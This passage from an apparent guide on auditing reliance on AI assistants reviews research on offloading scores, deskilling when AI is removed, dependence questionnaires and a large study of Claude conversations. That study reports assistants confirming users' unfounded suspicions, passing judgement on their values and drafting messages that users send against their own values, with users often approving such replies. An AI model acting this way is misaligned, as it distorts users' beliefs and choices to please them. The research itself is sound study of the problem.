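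Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over, instead of how much of the AI's output they keep. Their software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. A language model then picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the person took n steps and would have needed m without AI, then:

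offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here is how this might work when Mara answers an email from her manager about a delayed project:

| What Mara does | Steps with the assistant | Estimated steps without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the email | 1 | 1 |
| Gets a summary of earlier messages | 1 | 3 (find them, read them, note what she promised) |
| Checks her calendar | 1 | 1 |
| Gets a draft reply | 1 | 3 (list her points, write a draft, revise it) |
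| Corrects a date in the draft | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the reply | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **n = 6** | **m = 10** |

Her score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4, so the assistant saved her 40% of the steps. If she had told it to deal with the email and sent the result unread, she would have taken 2 steps instead of 10 and scored 0.8. The text she sent might have been almost the same either way.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who each built a small web application using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should give the one-hour group a higher score.

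| Average | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code that came from AI and stayed in | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported cognitive load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if time pressure had no effect. Of the measures in this table, only the offloading score differed significantly between the groups at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The cognitive load questionnaire measures how demanding the work felt, unlike other questionnaires that measure whether people feel dependent on a tool.

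The trial supports the offloading score, but it doesn't show that the simpler measures are useless. The share of retained AI code was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, a difference that might have been significant in a trial with more than 40 developers. A simple count from the same recordings also distinguished the groups, with AI involved in 16.4% of steps in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). An auditor could use that percentage without needing a language model to estimate how the work would have gone otherwise.

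In the recordings, both groups of developers averaged about the same number of steps involving AI (17 with one hour, 18 with four), so counting requests to the AI would have shown little difference between them. The four-hour group did more steps without AI. The one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, which rejected the output more often (22.8% against 15.6%).

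### Heavy use with good understanding

After the task, Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked, to test whether those who had handed more work to the AI understood the code less. Overall, the correlation was very weak (−0.145) and, in a group of 40, could easily be due to chance.

They then noticed 11 developers who had relied on AI moderately or heavily and still understood their code well. When these developers were excluded, the correlation strengthened to −0.440. This is a reason to investigate further, but removing the people who least fit a pattern will always make the pattern look stronger. Another trial would have to identify such users in advance, for instance by asking participants what they want from the AI.

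Five of the 11 developers said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. In an interview, one described planning back and forth with the model because they did not want to limit themselves to "one line of thinking". The highest offloading score among the 11 was 0.65, well above the one-hour group's average. A high score may therefore not be a warning sign for someone using AI to learn. These developers may also have been more skilled to begin with.

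The questions tested the developers' understanding immediately after the work. Measuring whether they could repair the code a month later or build something similar alone would require a test without the AI.

### Imagining the work without AI

The accuracy of the offloading score depends on the estimate of m. Padmakumar and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of a sample of the imagined steps, and over 85% received at least 3 out of 5. The offloading scores also stayed much the same when a different language model generated the steps. But estimates from different models can match and still misrepresent how a particular person works.

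Using an average person as the comparison is a serious problem for assistive AI. Suppose a blind man reads a letter by taking a photo, moving the phone, taking another photo and listening to the result, which is four steps. A sighted person would need only one, so the blind man's offloading score would be (1 − 4) / 1 = −3, as if the app had created work for him, even though he couldn't have read the letter alone without it. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that one general comparison may not suit everyone, and suggest tailoring it to the individual in future. The blind man's realistic alternative might be to wait until his wife gets home, and Mara's might be to ask her support worker.

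Steps are also a rough measure of effort. In Mara's example, pressing "send" counts as much as deciding what to tell her manager, and if she spent ten minutes thinking before she typed, the recording would show only a pause. An auditor could ask her to go through the list of steps, correct the imagined ones and say which were hard. She should also be able to delete parts of the recording, since screenshots of her inbox will include her colleagues' messages.

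### The same reliance for different goals

Padmakumar and colleagues judged the developers' reliance by how well the developers understood their code, and noted that a different goal could call for a different standard. For example, a developer who will maintain the code for years needs to understand it, but one who needs a rough prototype within a few hours may be right to let AI write nearly all of it.

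Ibrahim and colleagues propose calling reliance on the AI appropriate if the person gets the outcome they wanted, and over-reliance if they don't. For advice or planning, they would check the outcome days or weeks later. This works for tasks with no right answer, but it can count a failure as over-reliance even if it would have happened anyway. If Mara uses the assistant's draft to ask her manager for a lighter workload and the manager refuses, she has over-relied on the assistant only if she would have done better with less of its help.

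The auditor should therefore measure reliance separately for each of Mara's goals and compare it with her progress on that goal. An offloading score of 0.8 on routine email may be fine if she answers more messages on time and the replies are accurate. A score of 0.4 on preparing for meetings could be too high if she skips the steps in which she works out what she thinks. She might benefit from using the assistant more for email and less for meetings.

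## Measuring dependence by taking the AI away

An offloading score measures how much work Mara hands over while the assistant is running, but not how she would manage without it. The direct way to find out is to switch the assistant off and measure her progress again. The result is easy to misread, because someone who benefits greatly from an aid will also lose a lot when it is removed.

### Gain and erosion

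The auditor needs three measurements of the same task:

- P0 is the person's performance before they have the AI.
- P1 is their performance with it.
- P2 is their performance after the auditor removes it.

The drop on removal then splits into two parts:

P1 − P2 = (P1 − P0) + (P0 − P2)

The first bracket is the gain from having the AI, and the second is the erosion of what the person could do before. Here are two invented cases, scored by the percentage of a week's tasks that each person completes:

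| | Man with a good wheelchair | Woman with a writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before (P0) | 40 | 70 |
| With the aid (P1) | 80 | 80 |
| After removal (P2) | 40 | 55 |
| Gain | 40 | 10 |
| Erosion | 0 | 15 |
| Drop | 40 | 25 |

A drop alone doesn't show harm. The man's drop is larger than the woman's, but his case is healthier because he loses only what the wheelchair gave him. The woman gained only 10 points from her assistant but loses 25 without it, and the other 15 are for things she used to do herself.

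Erosion can also be negative, because people sometimes learn from an aid. *Coach not crutch* reports that practising with AI can improve people's writing skill. Someone who scored 50 before using the AI, 80 with it and 65 after it was taken away would have a drop of 15, which is the sum of a gain of 30 and an erosion of −15.

The gain can be negative too. Mara, for example, has spoken for herself in fewer meetings since she got the assistant. If she spoke for herself as often as before once it was taken away, removing it would have helped her with that goal.

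### Using a control group in place of P0

P0 goes out of date as the user's condition changes. Mara is still recovering, so after a year she might be better at running her week even if she had never had an assistant. If her unaided performance still equals P0, the assistant may have held her back, even though the comparison shows no decline. If a user has a progressive illness, the auditor might instead blame the AI for a decline that the illness caused.

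A randomised control group, like the heart patients who received usual care, solves this problem. The researcher tests the control group, who never had the AI, at the same time as the people who have just lost it. The control group's score stands in for P0 and includes any natural change.

Suppose two groups of trainees both score 50 at the start. Six months later, those who had AI score 60 without it, while those who never had it score 70. The AI group has improved, so it hasn't lost ability, but it has missed 10 points of learning. A control group alone can't distinguish missed learning from lost ability, so the researcher also needs a test at the start.

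Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give this comparison a formal definition. Their *skilling effect*, λ, is the result for people who had the AI until now and have just lost it, minus the result for people who never had it. A negative λ means that the first group does worse. Their *global effect*, τ, is the result for people who have had the AI throughout, minus the result for people who never had it. Subtracting one from the other gives the drop on removal:

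τ − λ = drop

This is the same split as before, but with all the measurements taken at the same moment. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating both effects by giving some people the AI throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they looked at, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the algorithm. Their definitions assume an algorithm that recommends one decision and stays the same throughout the trial. Most chatbots don't fit that description, though Wang and Baiocchi expect the same ideas to apply.

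### Losing the AI partway through a test

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

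The second trial repeated the first with 667 new people, and the third used reading comprehension questions with 201. These are the average results on the last three problems:

| Trial | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, repeated | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
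| Reading | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

(Liu and colleagues give the control group's first solve rate as 0.73 on their website and 0.74 in the paper.)

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who was bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, the AI group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group 43 of its 163, so more of the weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, everyone first took a short test without AI, and the researchers based exclusions on it. The gap in solve rates was 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant in the reading trial.

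In the second trial, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI:

| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| None | 12% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group | – | 0.77 | 0.07 |

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. In the last two rows, the people who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, although neither group had any help from it. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly. Similar differences may explain some of the poor results among people who asked for answers.

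The control group also practised on the problems that the AI solved for the others. Much of the gap could therefore be missed learning. There is also some sign of a decline, since the solve rate of people who asked for answers was 11 percentage points lower at the end than in the first test. But the first test had only one-step problems, while two of the last three problems needed more than one step, so the two scores can't be compared directly as P0 and P2.

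### Learning a new skill with AI

Missed learning is easiest to study when people start with no skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Then, without AI, everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio.

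The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and was not significantly faster. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers need the same skill to check AI-written code, so people who learn with AI may find it harder to avoid over-relying on it later.

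Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, were the slowest group and scored lowest, at 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had the AI write everything. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, though two people are too few to justify recommending their method. An offloading score might not clearly distinguish these two from those who just pasted in the code.

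Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated AI for help more often when help was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, though they may have found the puzzles harder to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think about when to hand work to an AI. People who received it did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI. That would be a good result for a tool meant to save time but a disappointing one for a tutor, which is supposed to improve people's skills.

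In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by recruiting through another platform and recording participants' screens. An auditor who switches off Mara's assistant should likewise check that she hasn't opened a different chatbot on her phone.

### Doctors before, during and after AI

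A 35-minute exercise can't show what happens to professionals who use AI for months. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured all three quantities in real clinics. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

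| | Before (P0) | With AI (P1) | After (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI and seemed to keep part of the improvement. But their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

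A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues had reported the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that the study compared unaided colonoscopies in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced AI. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms of the study. Critics noted that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or fewer advanced growths, though a loss of skill would be expected to reduce both.

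What counts as P2 also differs between the studies. According to Scientific American, the Polish doctors had the AI on some days but not on others, so they were still used to having it when they worked without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might appear during regular use and fade once the AI is gone. If so, both results could be right, and the Polish one would be a better guide to what happens during a brief outage.

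Neither study had a control group. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, an average of 17 months separated the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The evidence on the experienced doctors is stronger. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was taken away were 0.93 times their odds before they used it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study. The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a small lasting loss, but probably not with one as large as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

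### Two weeks without a chatbot

Removing an AI can also reveal effects on goals unrelated to the task it performs. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

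Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving someone from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). They did not spend significantly more or less time working, and their general emotional state did not change significantly.

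Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed. About 42% reported little or no change, and a similar share reported an improvement. Nearly 19% said they sought out more contact with others. About 8% said they asked people for things they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. Others mentioned having more free time or paying more attention during conversations.

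Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. By the end of the main experiment, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though the results were similar after adjusting for this. Everyone knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have felt less lonely because they expected to.

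The trial also provides little evidence about people who need AI to get through the day. Participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. A blind man who uses an app to read his medicine labels would probably refuse, and if he took part, he might see more people only because he had to keep asking for help.

An auditor who removes an assistant should measure the effect on all of the person's goals, including those the assistant was never meant to serve. Without the assistant's notes, Mara might have to ask a colleague what they agreed in a meeting. She would lose a few minutes, but she might enjoy the conversation, and it would give her practice in speaking for herself.

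### What a sudden drop can include

People may do badly on the first day without AI even if they have lost no skill. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again. One stopped polishing her English emails because she decided they didn't have to be perfect. Several misjudged how long their work would take, and one had to change her schedule or work overtime.

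Oh and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such problems as evidence of how people have reorganised their work around AI, not as a loss of skill. They are right that the two can look the same, but they did not test anyone's abilities, so their study can't rule out a loss of skill. All ten participants believed that using language models had held back their skills. One of them had no earlier coding ability to lose, because she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT.

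The auditor can tell a temporary disruption from erosion by measuring P2 more than once. Suppose the woman with the writing assistant scores 55 on her first day without it and 68 two weeks later. Most of the 15-point fall from her original 70 was then due to disruption or lack of practice, and only 2 points remain. The first score shows how a one-day outage would affect her, and the second shows how she would do if her employer cancelled the subscription.

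Liu and colleagues took only the first kind of measurement. Their participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the trials don't show whether the effect would disappear within an hour or build up over years. Some people may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. To reduce this problem, the researchers also gave the control group in the second trial a sidebar and then removed it. But that sidebar contained only solutions participants had already seen, so losing it was probably less annoying than losing the AI.

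Even lasting erosion matters only if the person has a use for the skill. Most adults can do without fractions if they have a calculator, though Liu and colleagues point out that children need fractions to learn algebra. Mara may not mind getting worse at sorting email by hand, but she would mind finding it harder to speak without a script. She may also need some skills to check the assistant's work or cope when it fails.

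Going without AI can help people decide which skills they want to keep. One of Oh and colleagues' participants, a graduate student in computer science, concluded that learning to code was not worth her time because she was a researcher, not a developer. Others realised they had been handing over work central to their profession. An auditor could ask Mara about her goals again after a few days without the assistant, when she would know more about what she was giving up.

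### When removal would harm the user

Taking away the man's wheelchair for a week would confirm that he can complete only 40% of his tasks without it. The auditor already knew this from P0, and the man would lose a week. For other people, the harm could be much greater. A blind person might take the wrong medicine, and Mara might miss a hospital appointment.

An auditor should remove an aid only if the person agrees, can have it back at any time, and won't be seriously harmed without it. Oh and colleagues told participants in advance that they could quit, because they expected the restriction to be stressful. Even so, someone who depends on a developer's product may find it hard to refuse the developer's request, so it is better for someone independent to ask.

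The auditor can often test the skill without interrupting the person's life. In a planned trial registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers will draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with and without AI. They will do this twice, three months apart, and raters who don't know which work involved AI will judge the quality. Similarly, Mara could sort 20 old emails without her assistant every few months. Her mistakes would have no consequences, though she might try harder than usual because she would know it was a test.

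Some questions require real conditions, such as whether Mara can run her own week. Several methods are safer than simply switching the assistant off.

Mara and the auditor could plan the outage for a quiet Thursday, keep her medical reminders on, and have her support worker available as backup. If the support worker steps in, the auditor should record it, because P2 would otherwise include the support worker's help.

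With *gradual fading*, the assistant could give Mara a full draft in the first week, an outline in the second, a list of points to cover in the third, and nothing in the fourth. She can stop the fading at whatever level of help she still needs, which also shows the auditor how little help is enough. But because fading gives her practice, it won't show how she would cope with a sudden failure.

*Natural outages.* When a service fails unexpectedly, a deployer can compare how people did before, during and after the outage. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a similar comparison. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. During the ban, experienced developers were no less productive overall, though they were slightly slower at simple tasks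 such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work. But the ban was short, some people got round it, and others may never have used ChatGPT. Technical failures can also take down other services at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether losing the AI caused a drop in performance. For example, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 affected other services as well as ChatGPT.

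*Repeated single-person tests.* The auditor could randomly choose two mornings a month for Mara to handle email without the assistant, and compare them with her other mornings. On its own, this comparison gives only the drop, because any erosion affects her on the unaided mornings too. To see the erosion, the auditor has to follow her unaided results over time and compare them with P0:

| | Emails answered on time with the assistant | Emails answered on time without it | Drop |
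|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Sixth month | 85% | 47% | 38 points |

If Mara answered 60% of her emails on time before she had the assistant, the gain is still 25 points and the other 13 are erosion of her skill, unless her health or workload has changed. The auditor should combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion, since two mornings won't include many emails. The unaided mornings also give Mara practice, so they may slow the erosion the auditor is trying to measure. If she wants to keep the skill, she has a reason to continue them after the audit.

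## Signs of dependence in questionnaires, conversations and model tests

Measuring dependence by taking an assistant away is slow and sometimes dangerous, and no deployer could do it with every user. An auditor can more easily look for signs of dependence while people keep the AI, by giving users a questionnaire, searching their conversations, or testing whether the model itself encourages dependence.

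### A questionnaire about dependence

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, describe a 12-question scale that they developed with 526 users of language models in the UK. Six questions cover *instrumental dependency*, which concerns decisions and tasks. The other six cover *relationship dependency*, which means treating the AI as a companion. In shortened form, they ask whether the user:

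| Instrumental | Relationship |
|---|---|
| feels less confident about decisions without it | tells it about their private life |
| loses track of time while using it | treats it as a real companion |
| finds tasks more rewarding with it | feels less alone when they need to talk |
| consults it on decisions they could make alone | finds that it adds to their social life |
| goes to it first for help with decisions | uses it only as a tool (agreeing lowers the score) |
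| feels uneasy making decisions without it | feels less need to talk to other people |

People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), so each half gives a score from 6 to 36.

The researchers started with 26 questions. They dropped seven because people with high scores overall did not reliably give higher answers to them. They sorted the rest using *factor analysis*, which groups together questions whose answers rise and fall together. If people who feel uneasy deciding without AI also tend to go to it first, one underlying tendency, or *factor*, may explain both answers. The researchers found two such groups in half of the sample and checked them on the other half.

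To check a grouping, researchers calculate how far the correlations it predicts differ from the real ones. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

Here χ² is the total mismatch, N is the number of people, and df (degrees of freedom) is the amount of information left to test the model with. For the 263 people in the second half of the UK sample, this gives √((133.98 − 53) / (53 × 262)) ≈ 0.076. Yankouskaya and colleagues treat values up to 0.08 as adequate. When they put all 12 questions into a single group, the mismatch rose from 134 to 508, which is good evidence that relying on AI for decisions is distinct from treating it as a companion.

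A second check is *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how consistently the questions in a group measure the same thing. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is roughly:

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable. The UK scores were 0.84 for instrumental dependency and 0.91 for relationship dependency, which correspond to average correlations between questions of about 0.47 and 0.63. A high alpha is easier to reach when questions repeat each other, and two of the six relationship questions are about whether the AI makes the person feel less alone.

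### The scale in other languages

Two validation studies tested whether the same groups appear elsewhere. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 387 people, nearly all with a university education. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 386 people in Spain.

| | UK | Turkey | Spain |
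|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| RMSEA | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, instrumental | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Alpha, relationship | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The questions fell into the same two groups in both countries, but the one about using AI only as a tool performed poorly. Removing it in Turkey raised the alpha for relationship dependency from 0.81 to 0.88, so the researchers left it out. It was also the weakest question in Spain, where they kept it. The question combines several claims (that the person uses the AI only as a tool, does not express feelings to it and does not expect it to understand them), and someone may agree with one but not the others.

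The Spanish RMSEA is above the usual limit. Tran and colleagues say that RMSEA tends to be too high in models with few degrees of freedom, and they give more weight to other measures of fit, most of which were acceptable. But the Spanish and UK models both had 53 degrees of freedom, so this tendency does not explain why the fit was worse in Spain.

*Development and validation of the German version* (Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026) also found the two groups among 402 German speakers, and showed that scores can be compared between men and women. *Development and Validation of the Japanese Version* (Tanaka, Furutani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale for Japan.

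For an audit, it matters more whether one person's score stays steady when nothing has changed. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues gave 55 people the questionnaire twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.70. They call this adequate, and for comparing groups it is. It is poor for following one person. Instrumental scores in the Spanish study had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the Turkish correlation applies there too, the smallest change that an auditor could confidently tell from ordinary fluctuation is:

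1.96 × 6.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.70)) ≈ 10 points

If Mara's score rose from 18 to 24 in six months, the auditor could not conclude that she had become more dependent.

The scale also covers only part of dependence, because its 12 questions are about feelings and habits, not how well someone does without the AI. One of the original 26 questions was about performance without the AI, but it was among the seven that failed the first check. Someone whose unaided work has become much worse could therefore get a low score if they haven't noticed.

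People can also answer the relationship questions incorrectly. Users may sincerely agree that a chatbot makes them feel less alone, but in the trial where people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, their loneliness fell slightly.

### A high score from someone who needs the tool

Suppose Mara answers the six instrumental questions with 6, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 5. She can't be sure she has remembered the facts, so she feels much less confident about decisions without the assistant and goes to it first. Her total is 25, about one standard deviation above the average of 18.0 for people in the Spanish study who used AI several times a day.

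A colleague with no memory difficulties answers 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. He also scores 25, but partly because he asks the AI about decisions he could easily make himself. Only the fourth question covers this, and the total doesn't show individual answers.

So the auditor would wrongly flag Mara if they read a high score on the scale as a sign of harm. She depends on her assistant, but nothing in her answers shows that this makes her outcomes worse. The researchers advise against reading scores that way. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that borrowing the criteria for addiction could make useful behaviour look like an illness, and Tran and colleagues say there is still little evidence linking dependence on language models to worse lives. But Yankouskaya and colleagues also define instrumental dependency as a form of "overreliance", which could lead readers to assume harm.

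The validation studies don't establish how to interpret disabled people's scores. The Turkish study excluded anyone with a physical or psychiatric condition that could impede communication. In the UK study, only two people used their AI purely by voice, as some blind people would, which was too few for the researchers to include in their analysis of how people use it.

An auditor who wants to use the scale with disabled people could add three questions after any high score:

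- What would you do if it stopped working tomorrow?
- Could you do this before you had it?
- Are you content to rely on it for this?

Mara might answer that she would ring her support worker, that she could not do it after her injury, and that she is content to rely on the assistant for dates but not for what she says in meetings. The auditor would learn more from these answers than from the 25.

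It would also help to ask how people use the AI's output. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a 20-question scale that classifies students' reliance by how much control they keep over the ideas and how critically they check what the AI produces. A version for assistive AI could distinguish a good day, when Mara decides what a draft should say and checks the dates, from a bad day, when she sends it unread. The scale is new, and its developers recommend a more structured expert review before anyone refines it further.

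### What counts as disempowerment

Studies of conversations examine what people typed, which can show signs of dependence that they might not notice or admit in a questionnaire. The largest such study is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that any of three things is true. Here is how each might happen to Mara:

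- **Her beliefs about reality are inaccurate.** The assistant assures her that a colleague's short email proves he is angry, when he was only in a hurry.
- **Her value judgements are not authentically hers.** It tells her that asking colleagues to wait while she finds her words is selfish, and she starts to think so too.
- **Her actions don't fit her values.** It drafts a message accepting extra work that she wanted to refuse, and she sends it.

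"Situationally" means the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered in this sense, although he has few options. London and Heidari's model is about the options themselves, so the two can give different results. If Mara's colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings, her options would shrink even if she saw the situation clearly and responded to it as she wished.

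Under this definition, neither heavy reliance nor deferring to someone is disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance as one of four *amplifying factors* that may make disempowerment more likely. The others are treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, and vulnerability, for example from a mental health crisis or isolation.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations without reading them

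The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion and each amplifying factor.
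3. It then wrote a short description of the behaviour behind each rating.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group with illustrative phrases in place of users' exact words.

The second step rated only the *potential* for disempowerment. A separate check looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
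|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |

Small percentages can still mean many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, out of 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users.

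The rates also differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. The overall rate should therefore not reassure a council that offers residents a chatbot for personal advice.

The potential for distorted beliefs came mostly from the AI confirming what users already suspected, especially about other people's thoughts and feelings. It seldom invented falsehoods. In cases involving value judgements, users typically asked whether they or someone else had behaved badly, and the AI gave a verdict. In cases involving actions, the AI often wrote complete messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

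Sharma and colleagues say that their figures give a broad picture rather than precise estimates. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a generous standard because it counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Small error rates can also distort counts of rare events. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations in 1.5 million, and if the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add about 750 false cases. The first filter had the opposite effect, since it missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

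The reliance category has the same problem with disability as the questionnaire. The model was told to rate reliance as severe if the user can't function without the AI, and one example of a severe case is the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Mara could truthfully say that on an ordinary day. The same group of conversations included people asking whether to shower or eat first and, more worryingly, people who avoided other help even when the AI recommended it.

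It is more useful for an audit to record whether the person has anyone else to turn to. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the remaining users had some human support, and the AI was filling gaps in it.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

For all three kinds of distortion, users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval was still above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted or judged against their own values. Users often expressed regret in the conversations with low approval. People seem to rate an assistant lower once they notice the harm, and it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

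A thumbs-up in this study applies to a whole conversation, so users may have approved of something else in it, such as a useful piece of information. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The finding still matters because developers use ratings and similar judgements to train *preference models*, which score possible answers during training by how much people would like them.

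Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. On these prompts, the selection did not much raise or lower the share of disempowering answers. The researchers acknowledge that the model used to identify disempowering answers was inconsistent, so the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

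### Did the problem grow?

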